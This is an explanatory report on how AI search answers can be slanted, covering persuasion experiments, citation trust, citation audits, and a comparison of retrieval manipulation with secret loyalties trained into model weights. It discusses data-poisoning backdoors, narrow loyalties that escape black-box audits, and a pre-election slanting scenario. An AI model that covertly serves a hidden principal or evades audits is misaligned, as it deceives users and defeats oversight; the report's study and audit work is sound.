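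The Guardian found that chatbots tended to cite Grokipedia on niche or highly specific questions. This is consistent with a data void, since a model-written encyclopedia can have a page on a subject that nobody else has covered. Most of the questions were not politically sensitive, and a citation doesn't show that Grokipedia changed the answer. A chatbot operator that distrusts the site can block it with one denylist entry. Blocking Wikipedia would keep out slanted edits too, but the chatbot would lose its most useful reference work.

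## What slanted answers do to readers

In small human tests of *FlippedRAG* and *DiscourseFlip*, documents planted to slant a chatbot's answers moved readers' opinions by 20% to 23% of the opinion scale. Most larger experiments on slanted search rankings and AI summaries found smaller effects on people who already knew something about the subject.

### The search engine manipulation effect

A search company can favour a candidate just by changing the order of its links. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) included in testimony to the US Senate. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Four used Australia's 2010 election, which the American participants knew almost nothing about. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election.

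Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and voted again. In the Australian experiments, everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring Julia Gillard first and another saw those favouring Tony Abbott first. A control group saw a ranking that favoured neither. The researchers calculated

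vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people in the slanted groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards.

| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Showed no sign of noticing the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 75% |
| San Diego, one opposing page in fourth place | 102 | 63.3% | 85% |
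| San Diego, one opposing page in third place | 102 | 36.7% | 100% |
| US, online, same disguise as above | 2,100 | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 99.5% |

The last column probably overstates how well the slant was hidden. Epstein and Robertson asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, to avoid suggesting the slant, and they acknowledge that this may have missed some who noticed. Noticing the slant didn't protect people, though. In the US online experiment, the figure was 45.0% for the 120 who noticed and 36.3% for the rest.

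### How many people changed their vote

These percentages are easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that the measure adds up the shifts towards all the candidates, while a real manipulator would favour only one. Among 1,400 people in the US online experiment, support for the favoured candidates rose from 701 to 961, a net gain of 260 people, or about 19% of the total. In India the gain was 77 people out of 2,150, and Zweig puts the effect there at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate.

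According to the paper's abstract, biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more", about twice the Indian result. Zweig traces the number to a recalculation that excluded 56 Indian participants who had turned against the favoured candidate. The researchers argued that a search company could identify such people and not show them the slanted ranking, but they didn't test this.

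Epstein has also often said that the shift reached 80% in some groups. That figure comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. Zweig objects that researchers who check enough subgroups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

### Replications and a field study

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with Britain's 2015 election and found a vote manipulation power of 39.0%. A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured reduced this to 22.1%, and adding a label to every result reduced it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between pages favouring each side.

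In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on the subject they were shown. The number who chose the side the search results favoured rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The first two experiments date from March 2016, so they are weak evidence of how people search today. Epstein took part in both replications, so neither was independent.

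Other studies have found a more complicated pattern. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), the slant of a ranking helped predict how far participants' opinions moved, but only when they clicked through to an article. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports that 19% of participants abandoned the search. The researchers think they were probably reacting against results that opposed their views.

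*It's the algorithm* studied a working search engine, analysing nearly half a million observations of people using result pages that contained links to misinformation sites. When the search engine ranked those links lower, people engaged with them less. Ranking evidently affects what people open outside the laboratory, but the study measured behaviour, not beliefs.

A slanted chatbot answer could influence people who would never have clicked on its sources, because the answer itself contains the sources' arguments.

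### Slanted AI summaries

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 US adults. Each participant saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same results without a summary.

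The participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far the summaries moved participants towards the side presented, compared with the control group. Cohen's d, in brackets, is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| What the researchers measured | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) |
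| Intention to use it | 0.15 points (0.09) | 0.35 points (0.21) |
| Support for related policies | 0.06 points (0.04) | 0.34 points (0.23) |

Attitudes shifted by about 8% of the scale. With a d of 0.25, the average person who read the summary of benefits would rank at about the 60th percentile of the control group.

According to the abstract, the summaries also changed intentions and policy support, but the two smallest shifts in the table could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

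Everything in the summaries was already in the search results. They changed attitudes by leaving out half of the argument, even though that half was on the same page. A chatbot that answers from a one-sided selection of true passages does something similar, but its user may not see what was left out.

Readers trusted summaries with either slant about equally and were no more willing to switch off one than the other. Xu and colleagues did not include a balanced summary, so they can't say whether readers would have trusted that more.

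The shifts were less than half the size of those in the tests of poisoned chatbots. One reason may be that participants only looked at a static page, while people in the poisoned-chatbot tests could ask questions. Another may be that half the participants finished the whole study in about four and a half minutes. The comparison is rough because the poisoned-chatbot tests had small samples.

### Chatbots compared with lists of links

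*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarises two earlier randomised experiments that compared search tools built on language models with traditional search. People using the language-model tools finished in half the time and made fewer queries. They were about as accurate as people using traditional search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Other experiments found that people ask for and read a narrower range of views when they use a chatbot than when they use a list of links. Chatbots that expressed opinions tended to reinforce what the user already thought. A slanted chatbot may therefore do more to strengthen the views of people who already agree with it than to convert its opponents. This would still help a government that wanted to keep its supporters, but the effect would not show up in an experiment that counted only converts.

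### Why citations raise trust

Citations make people trust AI answers more, even when the citations are bad. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US participants answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined these ratings into one measure of trust.

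Participants trusted the same answers more when they included reference links, and were more willing to share them with a friend. Broken, invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. References raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

The effect was statistically significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six subjects, which included gun control and immigration. People may rely less on citations when they already have a firm view, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

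Li and Aral also found that participants trusted text less when it was labelled as AI-generated than when the same text appeared as ordinary search results. This finding is less secure than the one about citations because it failed one of the researchers' own statistical checks. Highlighting the parts of an answer the model was uncertain about lowered trust, even when the display also highlighted confident parts. This gives operators a commercial reason to show citations and leave out warnings.

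Readers have a sensible reason to trust a reference without opening it, because citing a source makes an author easier to catch out and so is some evidence of care. Checking takes time and often turns up nothing wrong, and readers of a newspaper or a Wikipedia article can expect somebody else to do it. But a chatbot may write an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

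Readers can catch an invented reference by checking it, but the pages behind a one-sided answer may all be genuine, so opening them might make readers trust the answer even more.

### How often people click

Behavioural data suggest that most people don't open the pages behind an AI answer. A July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, cited by Aral and colleagues, found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. These figures exclude clicks on the summary's own citations. Another analysis found that the median share of searches ending without a click was 80% with an AI summary and 60% without one.

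The summaries probably don't cause the whole difference in clicking. In the 2025 searches by Aral's team, Google gave an AI answer to 60% of questions but only 12% of navigational queries, where people are looking for a particular website. Someone who types the name of a website will usually click on it, while someone who asks for a fact may find it on the results page even without a summary.

Links encourage some people to look further. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw an AI answer without them. People who trusted AI answers more also clicked more but spent less time, so a click doesn't always mean someone has read the source carefully.

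Some answers have no citation for readers to open. Google's AI answers showed references for only 50% of queries about Covid, compared with 92% of other queries.

### From an experiment to public opinion

These experiments measured opinions immediately after people saw the material. Epstein and Robertson accept that their effect may be temporary, since attitude changes in the laboratory sometimes last only hours. They speculate that hundreds of exposures would make the change last and grow. That is possible for someone who asks the same chatbot about politics every day, but an experiment with one 15-minute search can't establish it.

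The largest shifts also came from people with little reason to resist. Participants in the Australian experiments were Americans asked about foreign politicians, and Epstein and Li excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the subject. In the US online experiment, vote manipulation power was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. Xu and colleagues likewise found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people less familiar with the subject. Slanted answers probably influence readers most on obscure subjects, where readers have no settled opinion and data voids are common.

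Readers outside an experiment have other sources too. Indian voters heard from the parties and the press throughout the campaign, which may help explain why their views changed so little. Their familiarity with the candidates may also help explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

None of these experiments shows that a slanted search engine or chatbot has changed the result of an election. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race as

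W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access, u is the share of those voters who are undecided, and VMP is vote manipulation power. Zweig rejects the formula, but the arithmetic works if undecided voters start out evenly split, because each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

The assumptions matter more. In the researchers' example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%, so the margin is 2 percentage points. With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Both calculations assume that every undecided voter online sees the slanted ranking and that the effect lasts until polling day. If only 5% of voters asked a slanted chatbot about the election, the margin at the Indian VMP would be about 0.05 points. A dominant search engine might reach most undecided voters, but a product with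 as few users as Truth Search AI could not.

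## Slanting retrieval compared with training a loyalty into the model

An operator can also make a chatbot favour someone by training the preference into the model's weights. Research on secret loyalties has mostly dealt with this method, and its definitions don't make clear whether a slanted retrieval index also counts as a loyalty.

### Can a system be loyal if its model isn't?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, or principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by the research organisation Forethought, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Grok 4's searches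 for Musk's posts would not meet that condition if xAI's explanation is right.

Suppose a chatbot has neutral weights but its index favours one politician. Its answers advance his interests, someone arranged this deliberately, and users don't know. The model itself isn't loyal to anyone, because the same weights connected to a different index would show no preference. The chatbot as a whole meets the definition if the definition applies to systems as well as models. It can do so even if the operator knows about the slant, because the paper names company executives as possible principals and so can't require everyone at the company to be unaware.

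Some of the literature supports applying the concept of secret loyalty to whole systems. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), counts a loyalty as hard to uncover if access rules or practical barriers keep evaluators from the information they need, a description that fits a private index well. He also recommends that audits cover the whole AI system. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, include the infrastructure that runs a model among the things nobody should secretly alter. But Banerjee's discussion of retrieval concerns a document that triggers a loyalty already trained into the model. *The Easiest Route to Secret Loyalty* comes closer to the slanted index, since it points out that text supplied at run time can redirect a model whose training is untouched.

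The main objection is that a slanted index gives the model no aim of its own. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker gives a loyal model a general goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model works out how to pursue it in each situation. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates a motivation's origin (deliberate or accidental) from its content (loyalty to a principal, or something else). A slanted index has a deliberate origin, but it gives the model no motivation, so the question of content doesn't apply.

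Applying the definition to systems also makes it very broad. Several chatbots would have counted as secretly loyal to Thomas Germain for a short time in February 2026 because of their answers about hot dogs. It seems sensible to require that the slant persist across many questions.

Even then, a slanted index produces only a narrow loyalty. The research agenda sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and by how freely the model chooses its actions. A slanted index affects answers only on the subjects its documents cover, and only by changing the text the model reads. The comparison below therefore covers two ways of getting favourable answers, though only training could also produce a model that acts for its principal in other ways.

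### The two routes point by point

Outsiders who publish pages and insiders who control the index appear separately, because they have different costs and risks.

| Point | Outsider who seeds pages | Insider who controls the index | Loyalty trained into the weights | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and skill | Low | Very low | Probably high for a broad loyalty | Experiments on simple backdoors; otherwise reasoning |
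| People who must know | A writer and perhaps a client | One or two | Several, unless one engineer deceives the rest | Reasoning |
| Speed of change | Hours to weeks | Same day | Weeks or months | Public demonstrations of seeding; otherwise reasoning |
| Targeting | By topic, with no reliable end date | By topic and date | By topic or situation, chosen before training | Experiments on topics; reasoning on dates |
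| Survival when a new model arrives | Slant remains, but its strength may change | Slant remains, but its strength may change | Loyalty is lost unless someone or something passes it on | Experiments on retrieval with several models; reasoning on weights |
| Reversibility | Poor, because copies of the pages remain | Good | Good if the operator kept the old model | Reasoning |
| Traces | Public pages and payments | Settings, logs and citations | Training data and saved weights | Some experiments on detection; otherwise reasoning |
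| Deniability | Good until someone identifies the sponsor | Good | Poor if someone finds the training data | Reasoning |

### Cost and skill

The study in which 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor suggests that the training route may need little data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts those documents at about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that study's largest training run, but cautions that the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

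A more demanding experiment needed more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run a malicious command and that survived all later stages of training. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, a rare trigger phrase worked about 10% of the time in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 200 times less poisoned text, it worked 1.4% of the time in a single test run. A more ordinary trigger worked about 92% of the time at the 0.1% level, so success depends heavily on the design.

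Both experiments planted one fixed behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that training in a general goal would probably take much more data, because the model must learn who the principal is and what would help them in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much more data it would take.

An outsider who poisons training data also has to hope that the developer collects the pages, keeps them after filtering and trains on them in a way that has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Someone who seeds pages for live search also can't be sure how they will rank, but can see within days whether they are working.

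The two routes differ more in difficulty for insiders. Changing a ranking setting takes little skill, while training a loyalty takes data, computing power and access to the model. Banerjee thinks the hardest part would be getting the company to deploy the altered model. He also argued in 2025 that an attacker would gain nothing valuable from a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, and would wait for an AI that could do something like train its own successors. An attacker who slants retrieval doesn't have to wait, because today's chatbots can already repeat what they retrieve.

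### How long each kind of slant lasts

Sources differ on which method is more persistent, partly because they compare different things. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compares hidden instructions in retrieved text with a behaviour trained to appear whenever a certain topic comes up. It rates the trained behaviour as more persistent and harder to notice, since an attacker must deliver the hidden instructions through retrieval each time. But *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that text planted in a corpus can affect many queries and sessions. An operator who slants the index doesn't have to deliver the text again for each query and can keep the slant in place for as long as they want.

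The index also stays in place when the model changes. The language models that Kim and colleagues tested differed in how much of the retriever's bias they passed on, so the slant would probably remain after an operator upgrades its model, but it might become weaker or stronger.

The May 2026 essay *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* points out that later training may erase a trained loyalty even before the next model arrives, so the loyalty is most likely to last if it is added at the end of training. But developers keep updating their models after release, so training may have no real end. A capable enough model might pass its loyalty to its successors by interfering with their training. That would make the loyalty far more durable than any retrieval index, but the idea rests on reasoning about future systems.

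An operator who has a clean earlier version of the model can easily reverse an implanted loyalty by going back to that version, but loses any improvements made since. Without a clean version, removing the loyalty is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne explain that developers can't easily trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and that further training may hide the obvious signs while subtler ones remain.

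### Traces and deniability

Seeded pages are public, and some carry signs of manipulation. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested 15 ways of rewriting text to raise its position in a language model's rankings. For every method that worked well, a second model acting as a judge could tell the rewritten text from clean text. *GEO-Bench* still describes such text as hard to filter, so a search company can't simply remove it all.

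If a company keeps records of changes to its index, those internal records can show what an insider changed. Anyone who later obtains a copy of a model's weights can test the model again, but outsiders can't test last month's index unless somebody saved it. Otherwise, they have only the answers and citations that people recorded at the time.

Broad slants of either kind are easier to find than narrow ones. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political bias the least worrying form of tampering because evaluators can reveal it by asking many political questions, though people will disagree about which answers are neutral. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that narrow trained loyalties can escape tests based only on a model's answers, although checks of the training data detected planted examples.

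An operator whose slanted retrieval is discovered can say that it was improving quality, and that may be true. The Icelandic public broadcaster's unexplained absence from one set of answers shows that a suspicious gap can have an innocent cause. Training examples that teach a model to favour one politician are harder to explain innocently. But if investigators find only that the answers lean one way, the developer can blame the ordinary training data, because models often pick up political leanings from it. How much easier slanted retrieval is to deny therefore depends on how much access investigators have.

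The penalties also differ. Banerjee and Aarne say that an employee who tampers with a model could face criminal prosecution, although US computer-crime law is untested when the employee had legitimate access. An outsider whose domain gets blocked can register another one. An executive who orders a change to the company's own ranking may break election or consumer law in some countries, but hasn't accessed a system without authorization.

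### When retrieval slanting fails

Citations can expose the slant, as they did when Axios tested Truth Social's answers and found Fox News cited in every one. An operator could hide the links, but Li and Aral's experiment suggests that readers would then trust the slanted answers less.

Comparing different chatbots' answers also helps to reveal an insider's slant. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes this argument about trained loyalties, since one principal is unlikely to have compromised every developer. The argument applies equally to an operator's private index. Comparison works less well against seeding, because the same planted page can reach several chatbots through a shared search index.

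The model may also contradict the slant of its sources, as Truth Search AI did when it disagreed with Trump while citing outlets friendly to him. Training a loyalty into the model makes this less likely because it changes the model itself.

Outsiders also face competition. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, explains that when sources compete for a fixed amount of attention, one publisher's gain is another's loss. It cites evidence that the gains shrink, possibly to nothing, as more publishers adopt the same tactics. Rivals may keep spending anyway. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models publishers' choices about whether to manipulate rankings and concludes that capping how often manipulation succeeds doesn't meaningfully reduce the incentive to try. An insider can overrule these competitors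 in the ranking, but only in its own product.

Slanted documents have no effect on an answer when the model doesn't search. An operator can instruct its chatbot to search more often, though this makes answers slower and more expensive.

The biggest limitation of slanting retrieval is that documents about a politician don't give the system a goal to pursue in other tasks. Suppose the same AI system sorts letters from voters, writes software for the election office and helps to train its successor. A slanted index of news articles would affect this work only where a task happened to retrieve one of the articles. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* identifies models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, using everything they understand about their situation, as the most concerning. Slanting retrieval can't make a neutral model behave this way.

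### Three weeks before a vote

Suppose that an operator wants favourable answers about a well-known politician during the last three weeks of a campaign. Extending the earlier formula for Wikipedia edits gives

answers moved = n × t × s × r × c

where n is the number of questions about the politician each day, t is the number of days, s is the share of questions for which the chatbot searches, r is the share of those searches in which a favoured page reaches the model, and c is the share of the resulting answers that change. With invented values of 10,000 questions a day for 21 days, s = 0.8, r = 0.9 and c = 0.3, about 45,000 of the 210,000 answers would move.

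The operator can start slanting its index on the first day. The slant will probably have little effect on answers about an old and famous scandal, because the model learned about it in training. It could have more effect if a new scandal breaks in the second week, since the model depends on retrieval for recent news. But that is also when reporters are likely to compare chatbots, and a missing story is easy to spot if every other product mentions it. After the vote, the operator can restore the ranking the same day, but any logs of the change will remain.

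Some operators may not be able to train a loyalty into the model. A company like Trump Media, which runs its chatbot on another firm's technology, would need that firm's help or a different model. An operator with its own model would have to prepare examples, train on them, test the result and release it. If this took two weeks, the trained model would answer only 70,000 questions and would have to change about 65% of those answers to match the slanted index. If the model were ready on the first day, it would have to change about 22%.

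A trained loyalty would work even when the chatbot didn't search, and it might lead the model to play down the new scandal in its own words. But some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already test their models for political bias, so engineers might notice a clumsy attempt before release. The loyalty would also outlast the campaign unless the operator limited it by date or replaced the model. For a period this short, slanting the index is easier.

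The politician's outside supporters would have a harder time. Poisoned training data would come too late, because developers would already have trained the models that voters were using. Seeded pages could appear in search within days, but they would compete with extensive news coverage and pages from the rival campaign. Seeding would be more likely to work for a little-known candidate for local office, because a chatbot might find only a handful of pages about that person.

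## Measuring which sources AI search products cite

If a chatbot retrieves pages planted for a little-known candidate, it will probably cite some of them. Anyone can count a chatbot's citations without the operator's help. Since 2025, researchers have counted them in hundreds of thousands of AI answers to find out which websites the products rely on and whether their sources lean towards one side.

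### How a citation audit works

The auditor first has to choose the questions. Yang analysed about 24,000 real conversations from Search Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI search models. Most of the questions were not about politics. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, assembled 55,936 queries, mostly from subjects that were trending in the United States in July and August 2025. About two-thirds were related questions that Google suggested on its results pages, so Google influenced the choice of queries in a a study that compared it with its rivals.

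The next step is to collect the answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their ordinary web pages, because answers can differ when questions are sent through an API. They asked each chatbot each question once, which is enough to describe averages over many questions but not how a chatbot handles any particular one.

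The date of a test also affects its results. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results. CyberScoop describes a study of election answers in which Google's AI gave written summaries in the first round and only links in the second.

The auditor then reduces each link to its domain, so that every *New York Times* article counts towards nytimes.com, and calculates

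citation share = citations that go to one domain (or group of domains) / all citations in the sample

Next, the auditor rates the cited outlets. Yang took outlets' political leanings from a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registrations. An outlet scores close to −1 if mostly Democrats share its links and close to +1 if mostly Republicans do. Zhang's and Aral's teams used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose reviewers grade outlets on reliability and politics. Finally, the auditor measures how concentrated the citations are and, ideally, compares them with ordinary search results for the same questions.

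### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Gini index. It is 0 when every cited domain receives the same number of citations, and close to 1 when a few domains out of many receive nearly all of them:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

Here U is the number of domains, xᵢ is the number of citations that domain i receives, and x̄ is the average per domain. Suppose one domain has seven citations and three others have one each. The differences between their citation counts add up to 36, counting each pair in both directions, so G = 36 / (2 × 16 × 2.5) = 0.45.

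The index can mislead when there are many rarely cited domains. In Yang's data, these were the figures for news citations:

| Provider of the models | Gini index | Share of news citations going to the top 20 outlets | Number of outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 707 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 1,430 |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 881 |

Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's but relied less on their top 20 outlets. They cited hundreds of extra outlets only once or twice, which raises the index. Reporting the top outlets' share alongside the Gini index is safer.

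A small number of citations can shift the index in the opposite direction, because most domains then appear only once. This may affect one of Zhang and colleagues' main claims, that AI search products cite a more diverse range of domains than Google and Bing do. Of the six products they tested, only Grok and Gemini differed clearly from both search engines, and those two cited nothing in 82% and 38% of answers, respectively. ChatGPT differed clearly from Google but not from Bing, and the other three differed from neither.

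### What the main audits found

The table summarises the five main audits. The figures for NewsGuard's audit come from Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), an account of an article NewsGuard's analysts wrote for Politico Magazine.

| Audit | Sample | Products | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, July 2025 | 366,087 citations | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | 9% of citations went to news outlets, and very few of those to right-leaning ones |
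| Zhang and colleagues, December 2025 | 55,936 queries | Six AI search products, Google and Bing | 37% of all domains appeared only in AI answers |
| Aral and colleagues, February 2026 | 11,372 queries run from 243 countries and territories | Google's AI Overviews and ordinary results | AI Overviews cited more of the most-visited websites |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026 | 712 queries | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | About 16% of the cited pages they could read were probably AI-generated |
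| NewsGuard, September 2026 | 168 answers | Seven chatbots | 48.2% of answers cited a partisan site that looks like local news |

Two of these audits seem to disagree about whether AI search favours popular websites. Aral's team found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most-visited sites more often than ordinary results did. Zhang's team found that most AI products cited less popular sites than Google's ordinary results did. The median domain in Google's ordinary results ranked 746th in the world by traffic, compared with 713th for ChatGPT, 1,809th for Google's AI Mode and 3,912th for Copilot. The two teams tested different products with different questions and different traffic rankings, so both may be right, but their findings don't support a general claim that AI search favours either big or small websites.

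The 37% figure also needs some care because Zhang's team compared six AI products with the first page of results from two search engines, and six products will naturally cite some domains that two search engines don't return. Copilot supplied nearly half of the AI citations, so it strongly influences the pooled figures. Comparisons for single queries are more informative. On average, Perplexity's answers cited about 41% of the domains on Google's first page for the same query, while ChatGPT's cited 12% and Grok's less than 6%. Someone who gets a page onto Google's first page therefore has a fair chance of reaching Perplexity's users, but can't count on reaching ChatGPT's.

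OpenAI's models cited the narrowest range of news outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations, the Associated Press 12.2%, the *Financial Times* 7.0% and Axios 6.7%. All four had content deals with OpenAI, but as with Poynter's searches in Florida, that doesn't show that OpenAI ranks its partners higher.

Yang examined 1,534 cases in which a user preferred one of two answers that both cited news. Neither the politics nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant association with the user's choice, so an operator that quietly changed its mix of news outlets would probably lose few customers.

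### Pages written by AI

AI-generated text makes seeding easy, as the makers of the Apollo-9 wristband segment showed, though it isn't necessarily slanted or wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classed 3,056 of them as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

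The researchers treat 16% as a minimum because the detector misses some AI text. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that they generated themselves, but it classed as human 31.4% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content. If all 105 articles were AI-generated, and the detector missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. This correction is uncertain because some of the 105 may have had human authors.

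The researchers checked 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged and found no notice about the use of AI on any of them, so readers would have had trouble recognising these pages. About 28% of the domains had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of those domains had exactly one, so an operator couldn't remove most of the flagged pages by blocking a few websites.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

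NewsGuard's election audit concerned websites that resemble local newspapers but belong to political networks. One example, the Alaska Navigator, has the Republican-aligned group One Nation behind it. NewsGuard put election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites to seven chatbots. The published percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Number out of 24 |
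|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

With 24 answers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the five chatbots in between can't be ranked with any confidence. The overall rate of 48.2% applies only to prompts that NewsGuard built around these sites, and would presumably be much lower for election questions in general.

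Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. This is more worrying than the ranking, because it held for almost every chatbot and didn't depend on small differences. As with Clock Tower X's pages, readers saw the argument without the sponsor's name. NewsGuard, which sells source ratings, has a commercial interest in this finding too.

A month later, NPR found a similar problem in US House races. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), its reporters asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It belonged to a network of ten sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race. According to Bot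 Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half, cited at least one article from the network. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

None of this shows that the sites changed the answers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's analysts, who wrote that voters were being served "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". But a chatbot can cite a partisan page for a harmless fact, such as the date of a debate, or add the link after writing an answer that other pages support. The evidence of influence is stronger for the 7.7% of answers in NewsGuard's test whose text named a partisan site as the only source, and for the answer about McCann, which ranked a candidate by how detailed his published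 plan was.

A source can also influence an answer without being cited. In Zhang's audit, fewer than one in five of Grok's answers had citations, so Grok's citation shares describe only those answers.

### Wikipedia's share depends on the denominator

Several published figures for Wikipedia look like measurements of the same thing:

| What the figure measures | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|
| All citations by four chatbots (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | 3.6% |
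| ChatGPT answers that cite English Wikipedia (Ahrefs) | 21% |
| Citations and search results whose domains MBFC rates (Zhang and colleagues) | 32% |

The first figure is low because it counts every link, and chatbots cite thousands of websites. Wikipedia was still the most cited domain, with 1,189 citations. If each citation came from a different answer, 46% of the answers with citations would have cited Wikipedia. The third figure is high because it leaves out domains that MBFC doesn't rate, which are the large majority.

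Wikipedia's share is 32% in Zhang's 2025 figure and 3.6% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's 2026 figure, almost entirely because the two teams counted different things. No published audit seems to have tracked Wikipedia's share through 2026 with the same questions and products, so nobody knows whether chatbots now rely on it less. A change in marketing firms' figures, like the counts for Grokipedia, may reflect a real trend or just a change in a firm's list of questions.

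### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that an operator has begun to favour an outlet whose citation share used to be 5%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. This takes one sample from before the suspected change and one from after it. The number of citations needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

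where p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.08. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is about 1,055 citations per sample.

The formula assumes that the citations are independent, but citations in the same answer usually aren't. A search that finds one article by an outlet is likely to find another. If each answer has m citations and the correlation between them is ρ, the auditor has to multiply n by

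1 + (m − 1)ρ

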